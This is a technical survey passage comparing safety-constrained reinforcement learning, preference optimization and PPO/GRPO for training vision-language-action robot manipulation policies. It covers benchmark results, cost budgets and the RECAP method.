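Rare accidents are hard to measure with few attempts. If an event never happens in $n$ attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about $3/n$. Three hundred attempts without a serious accident are therefore compatible with a rate of one per 100 attempts. At that rate, a household robot that does 50 tasks a day would have a serious accident every two days on average.

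Other hazards involve no collision, such as tilting a cup until it spills. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where the robot must close a jar before lifting it. In a small test on a real arm, *SafeVLA-Bench* classed 4 of 26 successes as unsafe. In all four, the object slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box, and in only one did the robot also move another object.

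A policy can also look safe by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues found that VLAs not trained on the test tasks avoided violations in 78–83% of attempts, but broke a rule in 30–54% of the attempts in which they touched a relevant object. Fine-tuning π0 on safe demonstrations made it touch relevant objects far more often, so its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, even though it broke rules less often when it did touch one. GRAPE-Safety succeeds more often than the SFT policy, so inaction probably does not explain its lower collision rate.

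### Why a preference sets no limit

The preference loss does not specify an acceptable collision rate. If both attempts in a pair hit the obstacle, training still favours the one labelled the winner. The SFT policy collides in 66.5% of simulated attempts, so if collisions were independent, all five attempts at a task would collide about 13% of the time.

The ideal policy in (3) sets no hard limit on dangerous motions either, because its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is above zero for any finite reward. A low reward makes these motions rarer but not impossible. Likelihood displacement can even make dangerous motions that are not in the preference pairs more common.

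Preference training on a policy's own rollouts can also only choose among behaviors the policy already produces. In one *SafeVLA-Bench* kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a safety rule. These rollouts contain no safe success to use as the preferred example. The task may need different demonstrations, or the rule may be too strict for it.

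### SafeVLA's limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the objective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, maximise the task reward among policies whose expected safety costs stay within a budget:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le b_i \;\text{ for every } i \qquad (40)$$

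Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $b_i$ is the budget for safety rule $i$, and $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later steps slightly less weight. The cost $c_{i,t}$ is 1 when the robot violates the rule and 0 otherwise. The five rules cover:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in narrow corners
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on a table edge
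- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

During training, the costs become a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. The implementation adds the five costs into one total $J_C$ with one budget $b$, and updates the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 \qquad (41)$$

With the published $\alpha = 0.035$, an average cost of 12 and a budget of 2.3, $\lambda$ grows by 0.34 per update. The penalty weight on violations keeps rising until the policy meets the budget. When the average cost is below the budget, $\lambda$ shrinks and the task reward counts for more. A preference loss has no such feedback because it doesn't use the current policy's collision rate.

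The tests use a simulated mobile robot that has to find, pick up or fetch objects in houses. SPOC is the starting policy, trained by imitation. FLaRe is SPOC trained further by reinforcement learning on the task alone, and FLaRe-RS adds a fixed penalty for violations. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per attempt.

| Policy | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
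|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

*SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the three tasks' summed cost relative to FLaRe. FLaRe is a stricter baseline than GRAPE's in one respect, because it has already been trained for task success. But on the fetching task, FLaRe has three times as many violations as SPOC, so greater skill made the robot more dangerous there. Relative to SPOC, SafeVLA's reduction on that task is 42%.

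The 83.58% and GRAPE's 37.44% aren't comparable, because one is based on violations by a mobile robot in simulated houses and the other on tabletop attempts that involved a collision. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs with safety costs predicted by a world model, discusses both methods but compares its own method with imitation, a control-based safety filter and reinforcement learning instead.

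SafeVLA trained for 15 to 25 million simulated steps on eight H100 processors, with a signal for safety violations throughout, whereas GRAPE's real-robot preference pairs came from 75 attempts, or roughly 10,700 steps at the SFT policy's average length. SafeVLA also needs scenes that provoke accidents. Without them, violations on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per attempt and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Few laboratories would let a real robot learn from that many accidents. The only hardware evidence for SafeVLA is a demonstration of one pick-up task.

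The limit in (40) also applies only to the average number of violations per attempt. For the finding task, the limit was 2.3 violations, 20% of FLaRe's average, which still allows up to 23% of attempts to have ten or more. When the test scenes had different colours, the average rose above the limit to 3.1. Violations also count equally regardless of severity, so a bumped door counts as much as a fallen knife.

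*ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly argues that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. Its method learns to identify the states from which the robot can still stay safe, and trains the policy to pursue the task in those states and to recover near their boundary. Compared with SafeVLA, it lowers safety cost by 57% on average and raises success by 13 percentage points. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a constraint layer that acts while the robot is running. Such a layer can enforce a boundary directly, but only for hazards it can detect and describe.

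### Preference-trained policies on safety benchmarks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) review safe manipulation in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* and sort the evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. They find limited evidence for safety methods that shape the policy's actions, a category that includes preference training. They also argue that alignment counts as safety evidence only when it is tied to fewer hazards or unsafe states. By that standard, GRAPE's collision rates are empirical evidence of safety, but its higher success rates are not.

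Several 2026 benchmarks could provide better evidence. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests physical and semantic safety with VLAs fine-tuned on 19,700 collision-free demonstrations. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 hazard categories and also measures how long the robot remains at risk. Only policies used as released or trained by SFT have been tested on Peng and colleagues' 200 household tasks. The main LIBERO comparison in *SafeVLA-Bench* includes 16 policies trained by SFT and two trained by reinforcement learning, but none trained on preferences.

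However, *SafeVLA-Bench* includes a separate DPO experiment, in which π0.5 ran 1,600 times on LIBERO's spatial suite. Of the 1,577 successes, 202 broke a safety rule, almost always by moving another object more than 5 mm. Matching safe with unsafe successes from the same starting state gave 607 pairs. Both attempts in every pair complete the task, so unlike GRAPE's labels, these can't reward greater skill.

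The loss combines Flow-DPO with continued imitation of the safe attempts. These are the results over 200 test episodes from new starting states:

| Training | Success | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| SFT on random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| SFT on random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| SFT focused on the two least safe tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
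| DPO, pairs sampled uniformly | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| DPO, pairs balanced across tasks, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

The balanced DPO runs are the cleanest evidence that preferences can make a robot policy safer, because the success rate was already near its maximum. All three runs were safer than the original policy, with safety rates of 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. The advantage over imitation is less certain. The average safety rate is 2.8 points above that of the best SFT variant, a difference about the size of the sampling error, and the weakest run is only half a point above that variant.

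Most of the benefit came from a few situations. On the task of lifting a bowl off a small dish, unsafe successes fell from 15 in 20 episodes to between 5 and 8. Uniform sampling also helped there, but it increased unsafe successes on two other tasks. The test used the same ten tasks as training, and nearly all the violations were small displacements of nearby objects. The effect of such training on spills and hard impacts is untested.

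## Preference optimization compared with reinforcement learning on task reward

SafeVLA learned from a reward for finishing the task and costs for breaking safety rules. Most reinforcement learning for VLAs uses only a task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many preference methods compute their labels from the same success check. The two approaches can therefore start from the same rollouts and labels. When they do, any difference in results has to come from the training algorithm or the data it collects later.

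### PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task, training raises the probability of actions that worked out better than expected, and the updated policy makes new attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\kappa_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\kappa_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)} \qquad (42)$$

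where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the latest batch of attempts. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better action $a_t$ turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The clipping limits each update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability once that probability has risen by 20%.

PPO estimates advantages with a critic, a network trained to predict the future reward $V(s)$ from each state:

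$$A_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^j \big[\, r_{t+j} + \gamma V(s_{t+j+1}) - V(s_{t+j}) \,\big] \qquad (43)$$

PPO's critic helps with credit assignment. Suppose a robot grasps a cup well but releases it beside the saucer 20 steps later, and the critic predicts a 30% chance of success before the grasp and 70% after it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage is about +0.1 for the grasp and −0.7 for the release. PPO therefore reinforces the grasp even though the attempt failed, which a preference between whole trajectories can't do.

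Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), which describes a training framework for VLAs, presents it as a lighter alternative to PPO. The policy makes $K$ attempts at the same instruction, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ is compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)} \qquad (44)$$

Every action in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage, so the good grasp in a failed attempt is penalised again.

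### What a preference pair adds to a success label

If the labels only record success or failure, a preference pair contains no information that the reward lacks. Suppose a group has $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, and write $g(y) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$ for the gradient of one attempt. Pair every success with every failure and apply the TPO loss (14). At the first update every pair has the same weight. Each success appears in $n_f$ pairs and each failure in $n_s$, so the update direction is

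$$n_f \sum_{\text{successes}} g(y) \;-\; n_s \sum_{\text{failures}} g(y) \;\;\propto\;\; \sqrt{\tfrac{n_f}{n_s}} \sum_{\text{successes}} g(y) \;-\; \sqrt{\tfrac{n_s}{n_f}} \sum_{\text{failures}} g(y) \qquad (45)$$

The square roots on the right are the GRPO advantages from (44) for a reward of 1 or 0. With two successes and three failures, TPO gives each success a weight of 3 and each failure a weight of 2, while GRPO gives them weights of 1.22 and 0.82, which is the same ratio. This match holds for the version of GRPO in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sums over the steps of an attempt. *RLinf-VLA* divides that sum by the attempt's length, which corresponds to the averaged TPO loss in *STARE-VLA*.

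Preference training and GRPO both learn nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same outcome, because preference training can't form a pair and GRPO's advantages are all zero. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) discards such groups, and it stopped training early on LIBERO's object suite because nearly every group contained only successes. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) aims to recover a training signal from same-outcome groups. PPO can still learn from them because it compares each attempt with its critic's prediction, not with other attempts in the group, so five failures from a start where the critic predicted success still provide a training signal.

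GRAPE's full score contains more than the success flag, but a researcher could use the same score as a reward.

GRPO and PPO soon discard each batch of attempts and collect a new one with the updated policy. Preference training on a fixed dataset reuses the same pairs, measures changes in the policy against a frozen reference policy, and collects no attempts from the updated policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore use the next batch to penalise a mistake that training introduced, such as one caused by likelihood displacement.

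| | Preference training on fixed pairs | PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Which of two behaviours is better | A number for each attempt or step |
| Data | Recorded once, possibly by another policy | New attempts by the current policy |
| Exploration | None during training | Random variation in the policy's own actions |
| Limit on change | Log-ratio to a frozen reference | Clipped change per batch, sometimes with a KL penalty |
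| Main cost | Obtaining the labels | Running and resetting many attempts |

GRAPE and FlowPRO fall between the columns, because they collect fresh attempts between rounds of preference training.

### Methods with similar names

*TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes trajectory-wise group relative policy optimization, which, unlike the similarly named TPO, uses no preference pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a multi-stage reward function for each task, so that the reward increases as the robot approaches, grasps and moves the object. The advantage is a weighted sum of two comparisons. One compares an attempt's total reward with the group's, and the other compares its reward at step $t$ with the other attempts' rewards at the same step. The best weights differed between tasks. On LIBERO's object suite, the method did better overall than SFT and PPO, and Chen and colleagues put its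 training efficiency at two to three times GRAPE's.

*PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another method with a similar name, uses GRPO on task reward and gives extra weight to actions at turning points, such as the switch from approaching an object to grasping it.

Papers that use the word "preference" do not always train on comparisons. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) trains a policy for user preferences with a reward that has one part for efficiency and one for safety, and the policy receives the desired weights as an input. A language model translates "open the drawer carefully" into, for example, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO builds one fixed compromise into the policy, while theirs can change with each instruction. This is an advantage when code can measure what the user wants. However, their safety reward measures only low energy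 use and smooth motion, so a smooth movement that causes a collision could still score well.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) cites GRAPE as learning from human preferences, although GRAPE labels its preference pairs automatically.

### PPO, GRPO and TPO on the same reward

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* compares the algorithms most directly. It fine-tunes OpenVLA in ManiSkill to put an object on a plate, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The same reward determines which trajectory is preferred in each TPO pair. PPO did better than both GRPO and TPO, with two training runs per method. GRPO still did worse than PPO when every attempt in a group started from the same state.

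The study offers two explanations for PPO's lead over TPO: the sparse reward barely distinguishes one trajectory from another, and a fixed dataset stops matching what the policy does. The second is more convincing, because PPO had the same sparse reward. However, the comparison changes both the algorithm and the data. Running TPO in rounds, with as many new attempts as PPO, would separate their effects.

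The PPO recipe, RL4VLA, needs fairly little compute in simulation. Its main experiments took about 42 hours on one A100 GPU. It first imitates 140 demonstrations, which halves the environment steps needed but does not change final performance. The critic is a small network on top of OpenVLA. A separate critic achieved similar rewards but trained 35% slower and needed 83% more memory.

The study then compared PPO with SFT on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, beyond which more demonstrations no longer helped:

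| Test condition | SFT | PPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 12.5 |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 16.2 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 26.1 |
| Reworded instructions | 67.2% | 89.1% | 21.9 |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 45.8 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 45.9 |

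PPO's lead under the visual changes is about the same as under training conditions, so PPO didn't make the policy more robust to them. Its lead is much larger when the arm starts in an unusual position or the object moves. During trial and error, the policy misses many grasps and can learn to recover from them, whereas the planner's demonstrations contain no missed grasps.

*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) also reports this visual weakness in PPO-trained policies. When tested with new textures, lighting, target positions and clutter, OpenVLA succeeded in 77.9% of tests and π0.5 in 46.3%. Adding training objectives for visual robustness raised these success rates to 87.0% and 62.9%.

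### Reinforcement learning in STARE-VLA

Xu and colleagues tested preference training and reinforcement learning on the same models and tasks. Their full pipeline starts with imitation, followed by stage-aware TPO and then stage-aware PPO. The reinforcement learning baseline is RL4VLA for OpenVLA and πRL (described below) for π0.5.

| Average success | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
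|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.7% | 15.0% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Stage-aware TPO | 51.6% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 27.7% |
| RL4VLA or πRL | 92.5% | 70.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Stage-aware PPO | 94.6% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| Full pipeline | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

The best preference method improves on SFT by 2 to 10 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves on it by 22 to 56. Sampling error or picking the best checkpoint can't explain differences this large.

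Reinforcement learning had far more environment steps than preference training. On ManiSkill3, preference training had 50 pairs per task, or 100 attempts of up to 30 steps each, while each reinforcement learning run had 600,000 steps. That is at least 200 times as many if a run covered one task, or 50 times as many if it covered all four. On SimplerEnv, where an attempt lasts up to 60 steps, 600,000 steps amount to at least 10,000 attempts.

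Preference training ran for 50,000 steps, so it must have used each pair more than 100 times, while PPO on SimplerEnv made 100 rounds of updates with four minibatches each. This suggests that PPO's advantage comes from its supply of new attempts, not from more optimisation. GRAPE levelled off at 45.5% on similar tasks over repeated rounds of fresh rollouts, but its preference dataset had only about 80 trajectories. No published result shows what TPO would achieve with 10,000 attempts.

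Stage-aware PPO adds a reward for progress within each stage:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \qquad (46)$$

The potential $\Phi$ rises as the gripper approaches the object or the object approaches its goal, so moving closer earns reward, moving away loses it, and hovering earns nothing. This avoids a flaw in stage-aware TPO, where a hesitant reach can lower the average-distance cost. The extra reward matters most on tasks that the policy rarely completes by luck. On standing a peg upright, where OpenVLA began at 5.3% success, RL4VLA reached 32.0% and stage-aware PPO reached 89.7%. On simple pushing and pulling, the two methods finished within 5 percentage points of each other.

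### What the preference stage adds before PPO

The last two rows of the table differ only in the preference stage, which raises OpenVLA's success rate by 3.4 and 3.0 percentage points and π0.5's by 7.0 and 3.2. With 1,200 test episodes per result, the sampling errors are between 0.8 and 1.3 points, so the gains are probably real. They are also large relative to the few failures that remained before this stage. On SimplerEnv, for example, OpenVLA's failure rate fell from 5.4% to 2.0%.

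The comparison doesn't show that preferences were necessary, because the full pipeline had 50,000 more training steps and 50 more successful trajectories per task than PPO alone. Imitating those trajectories before PPO might have helped as much. The preference stage may also only speed up learning. In the RL4VLA experiments, a better starting policy learned faster but reached the same final performance, so a longer run of PPO alone might match the full pipeline.

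### Other results, including a contrary one

Flow-matching policies pose the same problem for PPO as for DPO, because (42) requires action probabilities. *πRL* (2025) offers two solutions, Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise. Both add randomness to the denoising steps so that each step has a computable probability, much as in FDPP. On LIBERO, π0.5 reached 98.3% after SFT on a few demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. SFT on the full dataset reached 96.9%, so reinforcement learning was more useful for reducing the number of demonstrations needed than for raising the success rate.

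Other benchmarks leave more room. The results table in RLinf's *πRL* documentation lists these success rates for π0:

| Benchmark | SFT | Flow-SDE | Flow-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 | 38.4% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| MetaWorld, 50 tasks | 50.8% | 78.1% | 85.8% |
| CALVIN | 57.5% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

The gain on CALVIN is only about 4 points at best, so large gains are not automatic.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) applies GRPO with a success-or-failure reward to a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The paper's conference version reports an 80% relative improvement on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Checkpoint selection affects these results, as it does in preference training. According to *Prism-GRPO*, the published scores combine the best checkpoints from three training runs. The runs peak at different times, so their average at any one point in training is lower.

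Preference optimization did better than reinforcement learning in one small experiment. On LIBERO's spatial suite, Liu improved on an SFT baseline of 72% with both GRPO, which reached 74%, and DPO with LoRA, which reached 78%. With 50 trials, GRPO had one more success than the baseline, and DPO had two more than GRPO. Liu notes that the reward function was under-explored and that the GRPO result can't support a claim comparable to the one for DPO. The result is at most a hint that GRPO needs more attempts and tuning than a small budget allows.

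### RECAP

PPO needs new attempts by the current policy throughout training, and these are hard to collect on a real robot. RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence used to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, can learn from all recorded attempts, including demonstrations and human corrections. It uses no preference loss and doesn't compute the probability of a flow-matching action.

After each batch of attempts, people label every episode as a success or a failure. A value network with a 670-million-parameter backbone then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with failed episodes given a large penalty. The advantage of the next $N$ steps is their total reward, at −1 per step, plus the change in predicted value. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 400 to 300 over 50 steps, the advantage is 50. If it rises to 420 instead, the advantage is −70.

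RECAP reduces this number to one bit, $I_t$, which is 1 if the advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ for the task. The policy receives the bit as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and imitates all the data with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big], \qquad I_t = \mathbb{1}\big[A_t > \epsilon_\ell\big] \qquad (47)$$

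where the usual flow-matching error replaces the log-probability for continuous actions. On the robot, the text always says "positive". Suppose the policy picks up a shirt by the hem 60% of the time and by the collar 40%, and that these choices have a positive advantage in 20% and 80% of cases. Among the positive examples, 73% are collar grasps, so a policy asked for positive actions will choose the collar 73% of the time.

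RECAP learns from failures by training the policy to produce bad actions under the label "negative", without pushing their probability down. No term in (47) rewards a growing error on these actions, so the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw with a pure preference loss can't arise in the same way.

Amin and colleagues always count human corrections as positive, as APO does. But they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve speed and fine detail, because even experts intervene inconsistently.

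The RECAP experiments covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. After on-robot learning, the policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and its failure rate roughly halved. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

RECAP beat PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which weights imitation toward better actions, when all three trained on the same shirt-folding data. The result is limited evidence against PPO, because PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts, and Amin and colleagues had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable on old ones. They also estimated PPO's action probabilities from the denoising error, the same kind of surrogate that Flow-DPO uses. They ran no DPO baseline, so RECAP and preference training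 have not been compared on the same data.

*Balancing Signal and Variance* also trains flow-matching VLAs by reinforcement learning on recorded data. Its method, ARFM, adjusts how strongly the reward influences the flow-matching loss.

### Real robots in 2026

Most reinforcement learning for VLAs still takes place in simulation. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) describes it as online interaction in simulation and uses PPO. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as robust but resource-intensive to train online. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as too demanding for updates while a robot is working.

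The number of attempts explains much of this. At one minute each, including the reset, the 10,000 attempts in Xu and colleagues' SimplerEnv runs would take one robot about a week of continuous operation. RECAP needed far fewer attempts, but they were long. Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions in each of two rounds of box assembly. At the limit of ten minutes per attempt, the two rounds would take 320 hours of robot time. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

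RECAP also relies on people to label outcomes, reset scenes and step in when the robot is stuck. Its exploration is mostly limited to the policy's own randomness, so it suits policies that already act sensibly.

Learned world models could reduce the number of real attempts needed for training. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* uses GRPO to train a policy on imagined attempts in about two days. It compares this with training on about 500 and 2,500 simulator episodes per LIBERO suite, far fewer than in most work with PPO. A vision-language model assigns the rewards by judging the imagined video, so they have the same weakness as preference labels from a world model.

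FlowPRO showed that preference training also works on real robots when an operator is available. Its tasks differ from RECAP's, so the results don't show which method is better.

### Forgetting under each approach

Reinforcement learning should arguably damage old skills less, because it changes the policy in small steps and trains on behaviour the policy already produces. The findings of *Simple Recipe Works* fit this view, but attempts at one task can't show whether the policy has forgotten another.

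Methods differ in whether and how they limit drift from the starting policy. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* trains its policies without a KL penalty. Yang and colleagues freeze the vision-language model and penalise the distance between the new actions and those of the original policy, with a weight that falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Amin and colleagues restart from the pretrained checkpoint in every round and retrain on all the data collected so far, which they found useful for avoiding drift. A preference method could use the same restart, but it would have to repeat earlier training.

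None of these precautions comes with a direct comparison. Xu and colleagues tested both approaches only on the tasks used in training. The RL4VLA tests change the objects, the wording and the scene, but the task is always to put one object on another. Measuring the average loss in (36) for TPO and PPO policies that started from the same checkpoint would be more conclusive than the current arguments.

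### When to use comparisons and when to use reward

A task reward is the better choice when a simulator exists, success is easy to detect and the policy still fails often, as in stacking cubes. The policy can easily make thousands of attempts in simulation, and the results above strongly suggest that this works better than training on a few dozen preference pairs. A reward can also express how much better one outcome is than another. RECAP, for example, subtracts 1 per step, so a fast success scores higher than a slow one, and any success scores higher than a quick failure if the failure penalty is large enough.

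Comparisons make more sense than a task reward when nobody can write the reward. A few can be enough, and Tian and colleagues used 20 rankings per task. A person can often say which of two folds looks better without being able to score either, and the judgement remains usable even if their standards shift from day to day. Comparisons also suit laboratories that have no simulator of the task and can run only a few dozen real attempts. Training on recorded pairs doesn't require the robot to explore, which matters around people or fragile objects, although the trained policy still needs testing.

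Training a policy to match a user's taste does not always require comparisons, because some preferences are specific enough to be judged yes or no. In one of Amin and colleagues' experiments, a folded shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. RECAP reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or extra demonstrations. If the preference had been for a neat-looking fold, the raters would first have had to agree on what "neat" means.
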